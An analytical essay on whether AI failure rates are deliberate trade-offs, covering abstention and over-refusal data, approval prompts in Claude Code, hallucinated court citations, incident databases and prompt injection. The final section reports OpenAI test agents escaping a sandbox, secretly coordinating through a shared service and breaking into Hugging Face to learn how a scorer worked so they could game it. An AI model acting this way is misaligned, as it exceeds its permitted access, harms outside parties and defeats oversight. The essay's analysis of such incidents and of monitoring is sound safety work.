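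### Nearly the same accuracy, far more errors

OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models shows how much the willingness to guess can matter. On their web page about the research, Kalai and colleagues give these results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

For every 100 questions, the older o4-mini gave 2 more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, o4-mini scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2/49, or about 0.04 points. Almost anyone who has to act on the answers would set a higher penalty. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51.

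The two columns show different models, so a changed setting alone doesn't explain the difference. The questions are also obscure (one asks when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president), and error rates in everyday use should be much lower. Still, o4-mini's error rate is hard to defend as a good trade-off. Users got almost nothing in return for the extra errors, unless they value getting an answer even when it is wrong.

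### Whether users would accept more "I don't know"

There is some evidence that people are more satisfied with a false answer than with an unexplained refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate an AI system's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health and law. Some answers were true and others false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with true answers. False answers scored about 0.75 points lower, and refusals without an explanation scored only about 1.2, well below the false answers. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so refusals did not score lower simply because the false answers had fooled everyone.

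Giving a reason for the refusal, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 with two refusals, but the improvement with four was not statistically significant. This suggests that developers may not be able to make frequent abstention acceptable by explaining it. Four refusals in 18 is a rate of 22 percent, less than half the 52 percent rate at which gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on SimpleQA.

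But a few refusals lowered average satisfaction only slightly, from 3.38 with none to 3.21 with two explained ones. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they hadn't asked the questions themselves and didn't have to file a brief or take a medicine based on the answers. Someone who has just been sanctioned for citing an invented case would probably rate "I don't know" higher.

Nahar and colleagues also found that participants didn't trust a system's answers more when it sometimes refused. They were right not to in this experiment, because half of the answers were false whether or not the system ever refused. The researchers had assigned refusals to questions by rotation and kept true and false answers equal in number. We can't tell from this result whether people would come to trust a system whose refusals prevented errors.

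Some users do welcome the change. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don’t know'* describes a post that went viral in August 2025 after GPT-5 responded that it didn't know something and couldn't reliably find out. One popular post is weak evidence, but it suggests that not everyone wants an answer regardless of its reliability. A developer could offer an optional cautious mode, which would also show how many people want it.

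### Filters and approval prompts

Safeguards against misuse and hijacking have similar drawbacks. Suppose 100 of a million emails contain an attack, and a filter catches 99 percent of attacks but wrongly blocks 1 percent of legitimate emails. It stops 99 attacks and blocks 9,999 legitimate emails, about 101 for each attack stopped. A stricter filter might catch the last attack, but it would probably block thousands more legitimate emails.

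Over-refusal means refusing requests that a model could properly have answered. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Bang and colleagues in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but wrongly refused 56.77 percent of the questions that had answers. They also cite a test in which the Chinese model Qwen2-VL refused 23.4 percent of harmless prompts. A secure design can reduce usefulness just as much, as CaMeL's lost banking tasks showed.

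Approval prompts make a person responsible for catching dangerous actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, adds that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. A sandbox instead isolates the agent from anything it could damage, but someone has to configure it for each new capability.

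Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives figures on how well the prompts worked. Users approved 97 percent of them, which alone proves little because most commands are harmless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

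An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands without interrupting anyone. Customers who adopted it also completed about 25 percent more code changes, though they may have differed from other customers in other ways. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss easily.

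If these figures are roughly right, the old design was slower and less safe than an available alternative, even though it had looked like a choice of safety over speed. Users would then have been giving up speed for very little protection. People who defend a failure rate as a trade-off have to show that lowering it would make something else worse. Here it apparently didn't, and nobody could have known that without measuring how often people caught a dangerous command.

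### When a trade-off counts as deliberate

Any failure rate could be the result of a trade-off, including one that nobody thought about. For a company to have chosen it deliberately, four things should be true:

1. The company estimated how often the system would fail, and how badly.
2. It considered at least one feasible alternative and compared the costs.
3. It recorded the decision and the reasons at the time.
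4. It took into account everyone who would bear the harm, including people who weren't its customers.

The first two conditions distinguish a choice from a habit, and the third lets outsiders check the claim. The fourth distinguishes a trade-off from indifference, because a company that leaves other people's losses out of its calculation in effect values them at zero.

Anthropic's change to approval prompts does fairly well on these conditions. The company measured two designs, published the comparison and graded the severity of harm in real sessions it had flagged for review. Serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those under the automatic check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It is doubtful that the change meets the fourth condition. A user can choose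 how the agent asks for permission, but if the agent deletes a shop's order records, the shop's customers had no part in that choice.

Showing that Gemma's threshold of 38.6 percent was a deliberate trade-off would take much more evidence. Outside researchers can infer how harmful an error would have to be to justify the threshold, but that doesn't mean anyone at Google made the calculation. OpenAI's ranking of answers records a preference, but it lacks the estimate of harm needed to derive a particular failure rate.

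### People who had no say

The most common objection is that the company benefits from the trade-off while somebody else suffers the harm. When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the opposing lawyer may spend hours looking for it, and that lawyer's client pays for the time, though neither of them agreed to use a chatbot.

In principle, Hand's formula already includes these losses, because L covers everyone's losses. Whether a company considers them depends on who pays for them. Harvard's *legal theory*, an introduction to the economics of liability, contrasts negligence, under which a company pays only for harm caused by unreasonable conduct, with strict liability, under which it pays for all the harm its activity causes.

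In the earlier example, negligence and strict liability both lead the company to buy the citation check and skip human review. But the victims bear the remaining $400,000 of harm under negligence, because the company took reasonable care, while the company pays for it under strict liability. So a failure rate can be the best overall and still be unfair to the people harmed, and compensating them needn't change the rate. With no liability at all, the company saves $200,000 by skipping the citation check, unless customers notice and leave.

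Some legal scholars think the formula is wrong for these cases. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* would keep it where the victim dealt voluntarily with the company. For harm to third parties, the article proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each side contributed to the harm.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* objects to adding up burdens across people. Suppose a filter would impose 10 cents' worth of inconvenience on each of a million users and save one person from an expected loss of $50,000. The total burden is $100,000, so the usual formula favours leaving the filter out. The article instead compares the largest individual burden, 10 cents, with the largest individual expected loss, $50,000, and so favours including the filter. This seems closer to how most people judge such cases, although it could also require enormous spending to protect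 one person from a moderate loss.

Defenders of the trade-off can reply that refusals also hurt people who had no say. If a chatbot won't answer a parent's question about a drug dose, the child may suffer. That is a fair point, so extra caution isn't automatically the considerate choice. But a company that relies on this argument has to count the harm from answering as well as from refusing, and user satisfaction is a poor measure of either. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of safety refusals, found that the way a chatbot responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in users' judgments of whether the response was ethically appropriate, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04 percent. If users hardly distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones when they rate a refusal, they can't be relied on to protect third parties.

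### Explanations after the fact

A company may also start calling a failure a trade-off only after someone complains. Almost any flaw saved somebody money or time, so the company can almost always give a plausible reason for it. An engineer who never considered a safeguard can truthfully say later that it would have slowed the product down. Any record used to show that the trade-off was chosen therefore has to date from before the failure.

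However, keeping records may increase a company's legal risk. Ford put its Pinto calculation in writing, and the appeals court in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* said the company's conduct showed "callous indifference to public safety". A cautious company lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to write such calculations down. If courts punish a documented calculation more severely than a failure to consider the risk, they discourage the deliberation they presumably want.

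The reply is that Ford's mistake was its decision, not keeping a record. There was evidence that Ford could have corrected the defects at minimal cost but put this off. A record is useful to investigators whether it shows a good decision or a bad one. If a company has no record, they can still ask whether the trade-off it claims fits what it did. A developer that says it accepted errors to make its system more useful should at least have measured both the errors and the usefulness.

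### Losses too large to average

Averages work well for frequent, small errors but are much less reliable for a disaster that may never have happened before. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a safeguard that costs $1 million a year isn't worth buying. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million a year and the safeguard is well worth buying. Ten years without a disaster would barely help to show which estimate is right, because the probability of ten such years is about 99.99 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second.

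The company's incentives are weaker still. If it has only $5 billion, it can pay at most a tenth of the loss, even under strict liability. Someone who accepts a small average loss also assumes they will survive the bad year as well as the good ones.

Supporters of error budgets can answer that they always meant to treat some failures as worse than others. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The number of errors may be the same, but Google recommends taking the whole service down in the second case if necessary. AI developers can similarly accept a rate of small errors while ruling out certain actions. For instance, Claude Code's automatic check is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command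 themselves. The check can still fail to recognise such an action, so the rule reduces the risk without removing it.

### NASA's formal acceptance of risk

NASA's handling of O-ring damage suggests that a written decision is not enough. On paper, the agency's analyses and signed waivers came close to meeting all four conditions for a deliberate trade-off, yet the damage it accepted kept growing.

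An error budget is supposed to prevent this by fixing the consequence in advance. If a service fails too often, releases stop, whatever anyone thinks of the latest failure. But Google lets a team that is struggling to launch new features loosen its target. For a video site, that may mean a few more failed page loads. If the developer of an agent with access to bank accounts did the same, the budget would offer little more protection than NASA's waivers.

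Google acknowledges that the system works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. Thiokol's engineers had no such authority.

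## The view that learning can occur while the count rises

A developer can make its product safer every year and still see reported failures rise, if people use the product much more or notice its failures more often. The number of reported failures equals the number of uses, multiplied by the failures per use, multiplied by the share of failures that people notice and report.

Suppose use grows twelvefold, which is about how much ChatGPT's weekly users grew between 2023 and September 2026. Over the same period, the developer cuts failures per use by 80 percent, and people become twice as likely to notice and report a failure. The starting numbers here are invented:

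| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 1.2 billion | × 12 |
| Failures per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | × 0.2 |
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 2,400 | × 2.4 |
| Share noticed and reported | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reported failures | 50 | 240 | × 4.8 |

Newspaper readers would hear of nearly five times as many failures, even though each use had become five times safer. Better reporting accounts for half of that rise. To keep the number of reported failures level, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate by almost 96 percent.

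A rising count of failures is compatible with a falling failure rate, but it is just as compatible with a rate that has stayed level or got worse. Showing that developers or users are learning therefore requires evidence about the other factors that affect the count. Invented citations in court filings are a good place to look for this evidence because judges record what they find.

### Court filings since *Mata v. Avianca*

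The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, according to Damien Charlotin's database. UNC Law Library reports that other courts had cited the ruling 289 times by June 2026, by one legal publisher's count.

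Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. He includes a case if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
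| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* and Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The latest comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

A running total can only go up, so new cases per quarter are a better guide to whether things are improving. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. If people are still using AI more each quarter, which seems likely, a falling count means either the failure rate or the share of failures that people notice must have fallen.

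Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But his list held only 712 in December 2025. It was growing by five or six a day, so another full month at that pace would have brought it to about 900. He probably found the remaining pre-2026 cases later, and he may still find more from the summer of 2026.

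The cause of the fall is also uncertain. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that citation errors did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models. If the models haven't improved much at this, search tools or people who now check citations may explain it. The fall isn't universal, either. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate tracker in Canada lists 8 decisions for 2024, 104 for 2025 and 146 for 2026 up to 24 September.

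The errors may instead have become harder to see. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. A judge can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case carefully to discover that it doesn't support the argument. If models shift from inventing cases to misusing real ones, courts will report fewer failures even if there are just as many.

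### How much the use of AI in court has grown

No one counts AI-assisted filings, but there are some indirect measurements. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million American federal civil cases filed between the 2008 and 2025 fiscal years. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 percent afterwards. Filings by these plaintiffs rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by represented plaintiffs fell slightly.

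Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing in a sample of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. Among complaints that didn't use a standard court form, the share showing these signs was 13.9 percentage points higher than expected from earlier years' writing. The flagged complaints contained more citations, which gives a model more chances to invent one. Cohen-Sasson shows that these changes came after ChatGPT's release but doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused them.

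A 55 percent rise in self-represented filings is far too small to explain the growth in known cases. American lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, by Vaquill AI's count of Charlotin's data, and then to 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Lawyers were presumably using AI much more, but 2025 was also the year Charlotin began looking for cases, and people started sending him more once the database was well known. The fifteenfold jump in 2025 therefore reflects growth in both use and reporting, and the records don't show how much each contributed.

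The comparison is a little easier between 2025 and 2026. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. The number of users can't grow much when four in five people already use AI, yet lawyers' known cases rose by about three quarters in less than a full year. Summer associates aren't typical lawyers, and each may be using AI for many more tasks, but the survey makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to new users.

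### Whose failure to learn?

Most people in these records had no lawyer. Of the 1,492 American entries counted by Vaquill AI, 885 involve self-represented litigants and 587 involve lawyers. In Canada, self-represented litigants account for 83 percent. In the British collection in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which reached 100 entries in October 2026, they account for 64 percent and lawyers for 18 percent, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that his figures don't show which group makes more errors per filing.

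The count can stay high even if everyone learns, because new users keep arriving. If 100,000 people a year used a chatbot to write a court filing for the first time, and 1 percent of them cited an invented case, the courts would see 1,000 such filings every year. This would be true even if everyone who made the mistake was embarrassed and never repeated it.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged came disproportionately from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites rulings in which courts observed that people without lawyers often don't know that AI can invent cases and can't use the commercial databases that would reveal it. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, calls it a scandal that free and low-cost AI tools have betrayed so many of these litigants. It is hard to accuse them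 of failing to learn, because the earlier failures happened to other people.

Lawyers have much less excuse. They have a duty to check what they file, and checking whether a case exists is easy. The Free Law Project, the charity for which Hicks writes, offers a free page where anyone can look up a citation. Since 2024 it has also run a service that developers can use to check all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection. An ordinary lookup would have exposed the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

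It wouldn't catch everything. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. About 53 percent were citations to cases that don't exist, 26 percent were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20 percent were false quotations.

Courts have tried to teach lawyers through penalties. In cases involving American lawyers where a dollar amount was recorded, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204.38, though some of these sums are the other side's legal fees. *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that courts raised their penalties after finding that milder ones hadn't deterred people. The European Court of Human Rights announced one of the harsher responses in November 2026, in *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), and noted that a cursory check of its own database would have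 revealed many of her errors. Canadian courts have been more lenient, and 77 percent of the filings in one review led to a warning or no recorded sanction.

A small penalty may deter few people if courts rarely notice the mistake. If they catch one invented citation in 20 and the fine is $3,000, the expected fine is $150, which is less than half an hour's fee for a lawyer who charges $400 an hour. The catch rate is a guess, and the estimate leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking AI's work can use up the hours it saved. It also cites research that found service workers didn't check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

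Well-resourced people have also made the mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge after a law clerk's use of AI put a nonexistent decision and fictitious witnesses into a court order. These people had heard the warnings and could have checked, so failed learning is a fair description.

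The legal profession as a whole is slowly changing its rules. In May 2026, almost three years after *Mata v. Avianca*, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. *Commit or Abstain?* lists similar proposals in California and Texas. Unlike publicity about someone else's fine, such a rule reaches newcomers when they file.

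AI developers can reach first-time litigants before they file. A self-represented tenant may go to court only once, but the company whose chatbot writes her filing has already seen thousands of first attempts like hers. It can learn from those attempts, for instance by having the chatbot look up each case before citing it.

### New variants and new products

A count can also stay high because attackers adapt. If a developer blocks every hostile email that uses a known trick, attackers will try a different one. A list of prompt injections would then show no fewer successes, even though the developer had fixed every weakness it knew about. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the developer should have learned. It has learned to stop particular messages, but if the lesson was that an agent reading strangers' text shouldn't have access to the whole mailbox, the developer may not have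 learned that.

New products can similarly reopen an old weakness. A prompt injection that could only spoil a summary in a chatbot became more serious when companies connected the model to email. Lawyers have also seen an old weakness reappear in legal research products. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using a tool sold by Westlaw, and the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

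A change in the mix of products can even raise the overall failure rate while every product improves:

| | Chatbot | Agent | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year: share of uses | 95% | 5% | |
| First year: failure rate | 1% | 10% | 1.45% |
| Second year: share of uses | 50% | 50% | |
| Second year: failure rate | 0.5% | 5% | 2.75% |

The failure rates of the company's chatbot and its agent have both halved, but the overall rate has almost doubled because people moved to the agent, which fails ten times as often. The separate rates are the better measure of the engineers' work. The overall increase is still real, and it reflects the company's decision to sell the agent.

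### Incident databases

Charlotin's list is an incident database for one kind of failure. Others, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, try to cover AI as a whole. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) examines how such databases define, collect and classify their entries.

AI incident databases count different things. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If an agent tries to delete a company's files and a backup saves them, the event might count under the first standard but not the second. There is also no agreed rule on whether a repeated failure is a new incident or part of the old one. This is a problem for anyone studying recurrence, because a thousand invented citations could count as a thousand incidents or as one.

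Much of what happens never reaches these lists. The OECD's monitor draws on news reports, and the AI Incident Database relies partly on reports from the public, which it encourages with a leaderboard of contributors. An energetic volunteer can therefore raise the count without any change in AI. Failures that attract no public attention are left out. Most near misses are also missing because AI, unlike other high-risk industries, has no widely used system for collecting them. Companies' own monitoring misses failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

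Even counts of published court decisions differ. In the same week of early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 cases from American courts, while the legal publishers Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797 from the same courts. The largest count is a third higher than the smallest.

New laws will probably raise the count of known incidents even if AI is no more dangerous, because companies will have to report events they used to keep to themselves. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But these requirements cover only severe cases, so an invented citation would rarely qualify.

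### What researchers measure instead

Researchers who study organizational learning often ask whether an organization's accident rate falls after it has had accidents. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied this question in American commercial airlines in a 2002 article, using accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes push investigators to look beyond simple answers such as blaming the pilot. The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, while airlines with a broad range of operations learned more from other companies and from general improvements in technology.

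In a 2009 study of American coal mines, Peter Madsen found that mines learned from minor accidents as well as major ones, and from other mines' accidents as well as their own. If AI companies learn the same way, a company can improve without a catastrophe of its own, and it can reasonably be expected to learn from a competitor's.

The airline result may help explain why the courts' lesson has spread so slowly. Nearly every ruling on an invented citation identifies the same cause, a person who didn't check it, much as an accident report might blame the pilot. Another hundred such rulings would add little to our understanding of why people don't check or how software might check for them.

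Another approach is to follow the changes people promise after a failure. Pope and Sillito (2026) did this for Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, which publishes its incident reports and most of its engineering records. They collected 477 reports from 2015 to 2024, containing 1,362 proposed actions. They compared 810 tasks arising from these reports with a random sample of 492 other engineering tasks.

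Engineers had completed 72.6 percent of the tasks that followed incidents, against 61.6 percent of the others. Most of the difference arose because more of the other tasks turned out to be duplicates or invalid, so it is weak evidence of a commitment to learning. Engineers openly declined about 7 percent in both groups. The tasks that followed incidents also stayed open longer, with a median of 68 days before they were completed or abandoned, compared with 29 for the others. A quarter of the tasks that followed incidents stayed open for more than 447 days. A higher priority generally made no difference to how long a task took.

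Thirty percent of the proposed actions had no link to any task or code change. Some engineers may have done the work without recording the connection, but earlier research that Pope and Sillito summarise suggests that many such plans are not carried out, because organizations run short of time, nobody is responsible for the action, or quick repairs take priority over work on deeper causes.

Wikimedia's record shows whether people acted, which is close to what defines failed learning, but it doesn't show whether the actions worked. The number of incident reports fell from 124 in 2015–16 to 55 in 2023–24. That could mean that the changes prevented incidents or that engineers wrote up fewer of them, and a rising count is ambiguous in the same way.

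### Expanding use is a decision

Critics can accept the arithmetic and still object when a company explains more failures by growth in use, because the company wanted that growth and worked for it. In the example at the start, the company cut its failure rate to a fifth but let use grow twelvefold, so failures rose to 2.4 times the earlier number. If it had let use grow only fivefold, the number of failures would have stayed level.

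The company can reply that holding back growth also holds back the benefits, and that customers might go to a rival with a worse product. A person who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with imperfect help than with none. That is plausible, but the evidence from courts is discouraging so far. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with signs of AI writing and 53.6 percent of comparable ones without, and the flagged complaints won no more often. (The people who used AI may have had weaker cases to begin with.)

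Whether the rate or the number of failures matters more also depends on who is harmed. A user deciding whether to ask a chatbot one more question cares about the rate, because it gives the risk of that question. A judge can't choose how many AI-assisted filings arrive, so the number matters more to her. Charlotin concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". He has a point about scale, since his list had about 720 federal cases in June 2026, after three years, while American federal courts receive around 150,000 new civil cases a year, even excluding prisoners' petitions. But his list includes only the fabrications that someone caught.

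AI creates some work for courts even when it makes no errors. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said in August 2026 that self-represented people's filings were better written but contained more fictitious references, and Droit-inc reports that courts now have to verify references one by one. A clerk has to check 50 citations even if all of them turn out to be genuine. This work grows with AI use and will continue until the failure rate is low enough for courts to stop checking.

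### What companies would have to disclose

The most damaging objection is that nobody outside the companies can test the claim. Rearranging the formula gives

change in failure rate = change in reported failures ÷ (change in use × change in share noticed)

If reported failures grew by a factor of 4.8 while the share of failures noticed doubled, actual failures grew by a factor of 2.4. The failure rate then fell by 80 percent if use grew twelvefold, stayed the same if use grew by a factor of 2.4, and rose by 20 percent if use only doubled. A company that doesn't publish its usage figures can always suggest that use grew enough for the rate to have fallen.

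The total number of users wouldn't be enough either, because most chatbot users aren't writing legal briefs. To test the claim for invented citations, a company would have to publish how many conversations included a request for legal authorities and how many invented cases it found in a random sample of the answers. It would need to use the same definition each year, report each product separately, and say when it changed how it looks for failures. For an agent, it would have to publish how many tasks involved reading text from strangers, and in how many of those the agent obeyed instructions planted in the text.

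These figures are totals, and OpenAI has published more delicate ones, although companies will object that usage data are commercially sensitive and conversations are private. Particle News' *Studies flag ongoing chatbot errors as OpenAI publishes mental health usage data* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of about 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of possible suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also reported how often GPT-5 responded as intended in its tests of other mental health emergencies. So, at least when it chose to, OpenAI has been able to estimate how often a dangerous situation arises and how well its model handles it.

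Outsiders could do much of this work for court filings without the companies. İlter (2026) tried to trace all 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI and could not find 17 percent of them. An untraceable citation isn't necessarily an invented one, and 50 papers is a small sample, but he could calculate a rate because he knew how many citations he had checked. Somebody could do the same with briefs, using the Free Law Project's lookup service and checking by hand any cases it fails to find. With 10,000 randomly chosen filings a year, a fall from 1 percent to half a percent would mean roughly 100 affected filings in one year and 50 in the next, a difference far too large to be chance. This would show whether courts were receiving fewer invented cases per filing, but not whether the change came from the models or the people using them.

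Prompt injection leaves no such public record. Only the companies know how many emails and web pages their agents read, and they may not know how many of those contained an attack that worked. If they publish a rate, an outside auditor should choose the sample and judge which cases meet the definition of a failure, because a company that counts its own failures can lower the rate just by classifying fewer cases as failures.

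## Were known remedies left unused? The AI agent incidents of 2026

An unsolved technical problem doesn't excuse the next failure if the developer knew of a feasible remedy and didn't use it. The agent incidents of 2026 are a good test of whether developers did this, because several of the organizations involved published accounts, with dates, of what their staff had seen and done.

### When a remedy was known and feasible

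People can know of a remedy without being able to use it. An engineer at another company may have described it at a conference, or a junior employee may have seen the need for it and told nobody. It seems fair to say that an organization knew of a remedy if the remedy was standard and its own staff had already seen the failure. A manager who could have acted but was never told may be excused, but the organization is still responsible for how warnings are passed on.

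A remedy is feasible if the organization could have put it in place in time, with the people and tools it had, without defeating the purpose of the work. The best evidence is that the organization was already using the remedy elsewhere, or that a comparable organization was using it. A fix made within weeks of a disaster is weaker evidence, because the organization may have released money and staff that it would not have released before.

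Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose one in 500 alerts of a certain kind comes before a break-in costing $5 million, and stopping the work costs $20,000 each time. The expected loss per alert is $10,000, so carrying on is reasonable. If the rate is one in 100, the expected loss is $50,000 and staff should stop. An investigator who works backwards from a break-in sees only the alert that preceded it, so they also need to find out how many similar alerts came to nothing.

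### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In one test, ExploitGym, agents had to develop working attacks on vulnerable programs. The agents ran in sandboxes and were supposed to have no internet access. They could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted for them. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

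OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that shows what its staff noticed and when:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
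| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, which had crashed | Staff took it offline, closed the routes they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI stopped the test, told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

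The breach came from the tests that resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

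Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they couldn't solve.

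In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post from the same day, OpenAI instead writes "should have", which admits that the signals called for an earlier response and not only that one was possible.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. Responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but this was all happening inside OpenAI's own systems, during a test that asked the agents to attack software. If staff had seen many such alerts turn out to be harmless, carrying on may have looked sensible.

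OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on 7 July is much harder to defend. By then, staff knew the alert was serious because they had confirmed that agents had taken over a shared service. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and ran the same kind of test again, much as NASA's engineers repaired the latest O-ring damage and flew. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until it understood how the agents had been working together. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company did something similar with another model when it paused limited internal use, built better safeguards based on the failures it had seen, and then restored access.

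OpenAI says the leaders handling the July alarm didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. But the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew something that its decision-makers did not, which is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

### Safeguards that OpenAI already had

OpenAI also had a tool that might have caught the agents. Its models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second system can check that text for signs of cheating or attempts to get around restrictions. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the tests that led to the breach. Its use of the monitors elsewhere shows that the remedy was known and feasible.

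OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For its review of the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of these kinds of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, OpenAI is partly testing them on the same incident it used to improve them, so its estimate may be too favourable.

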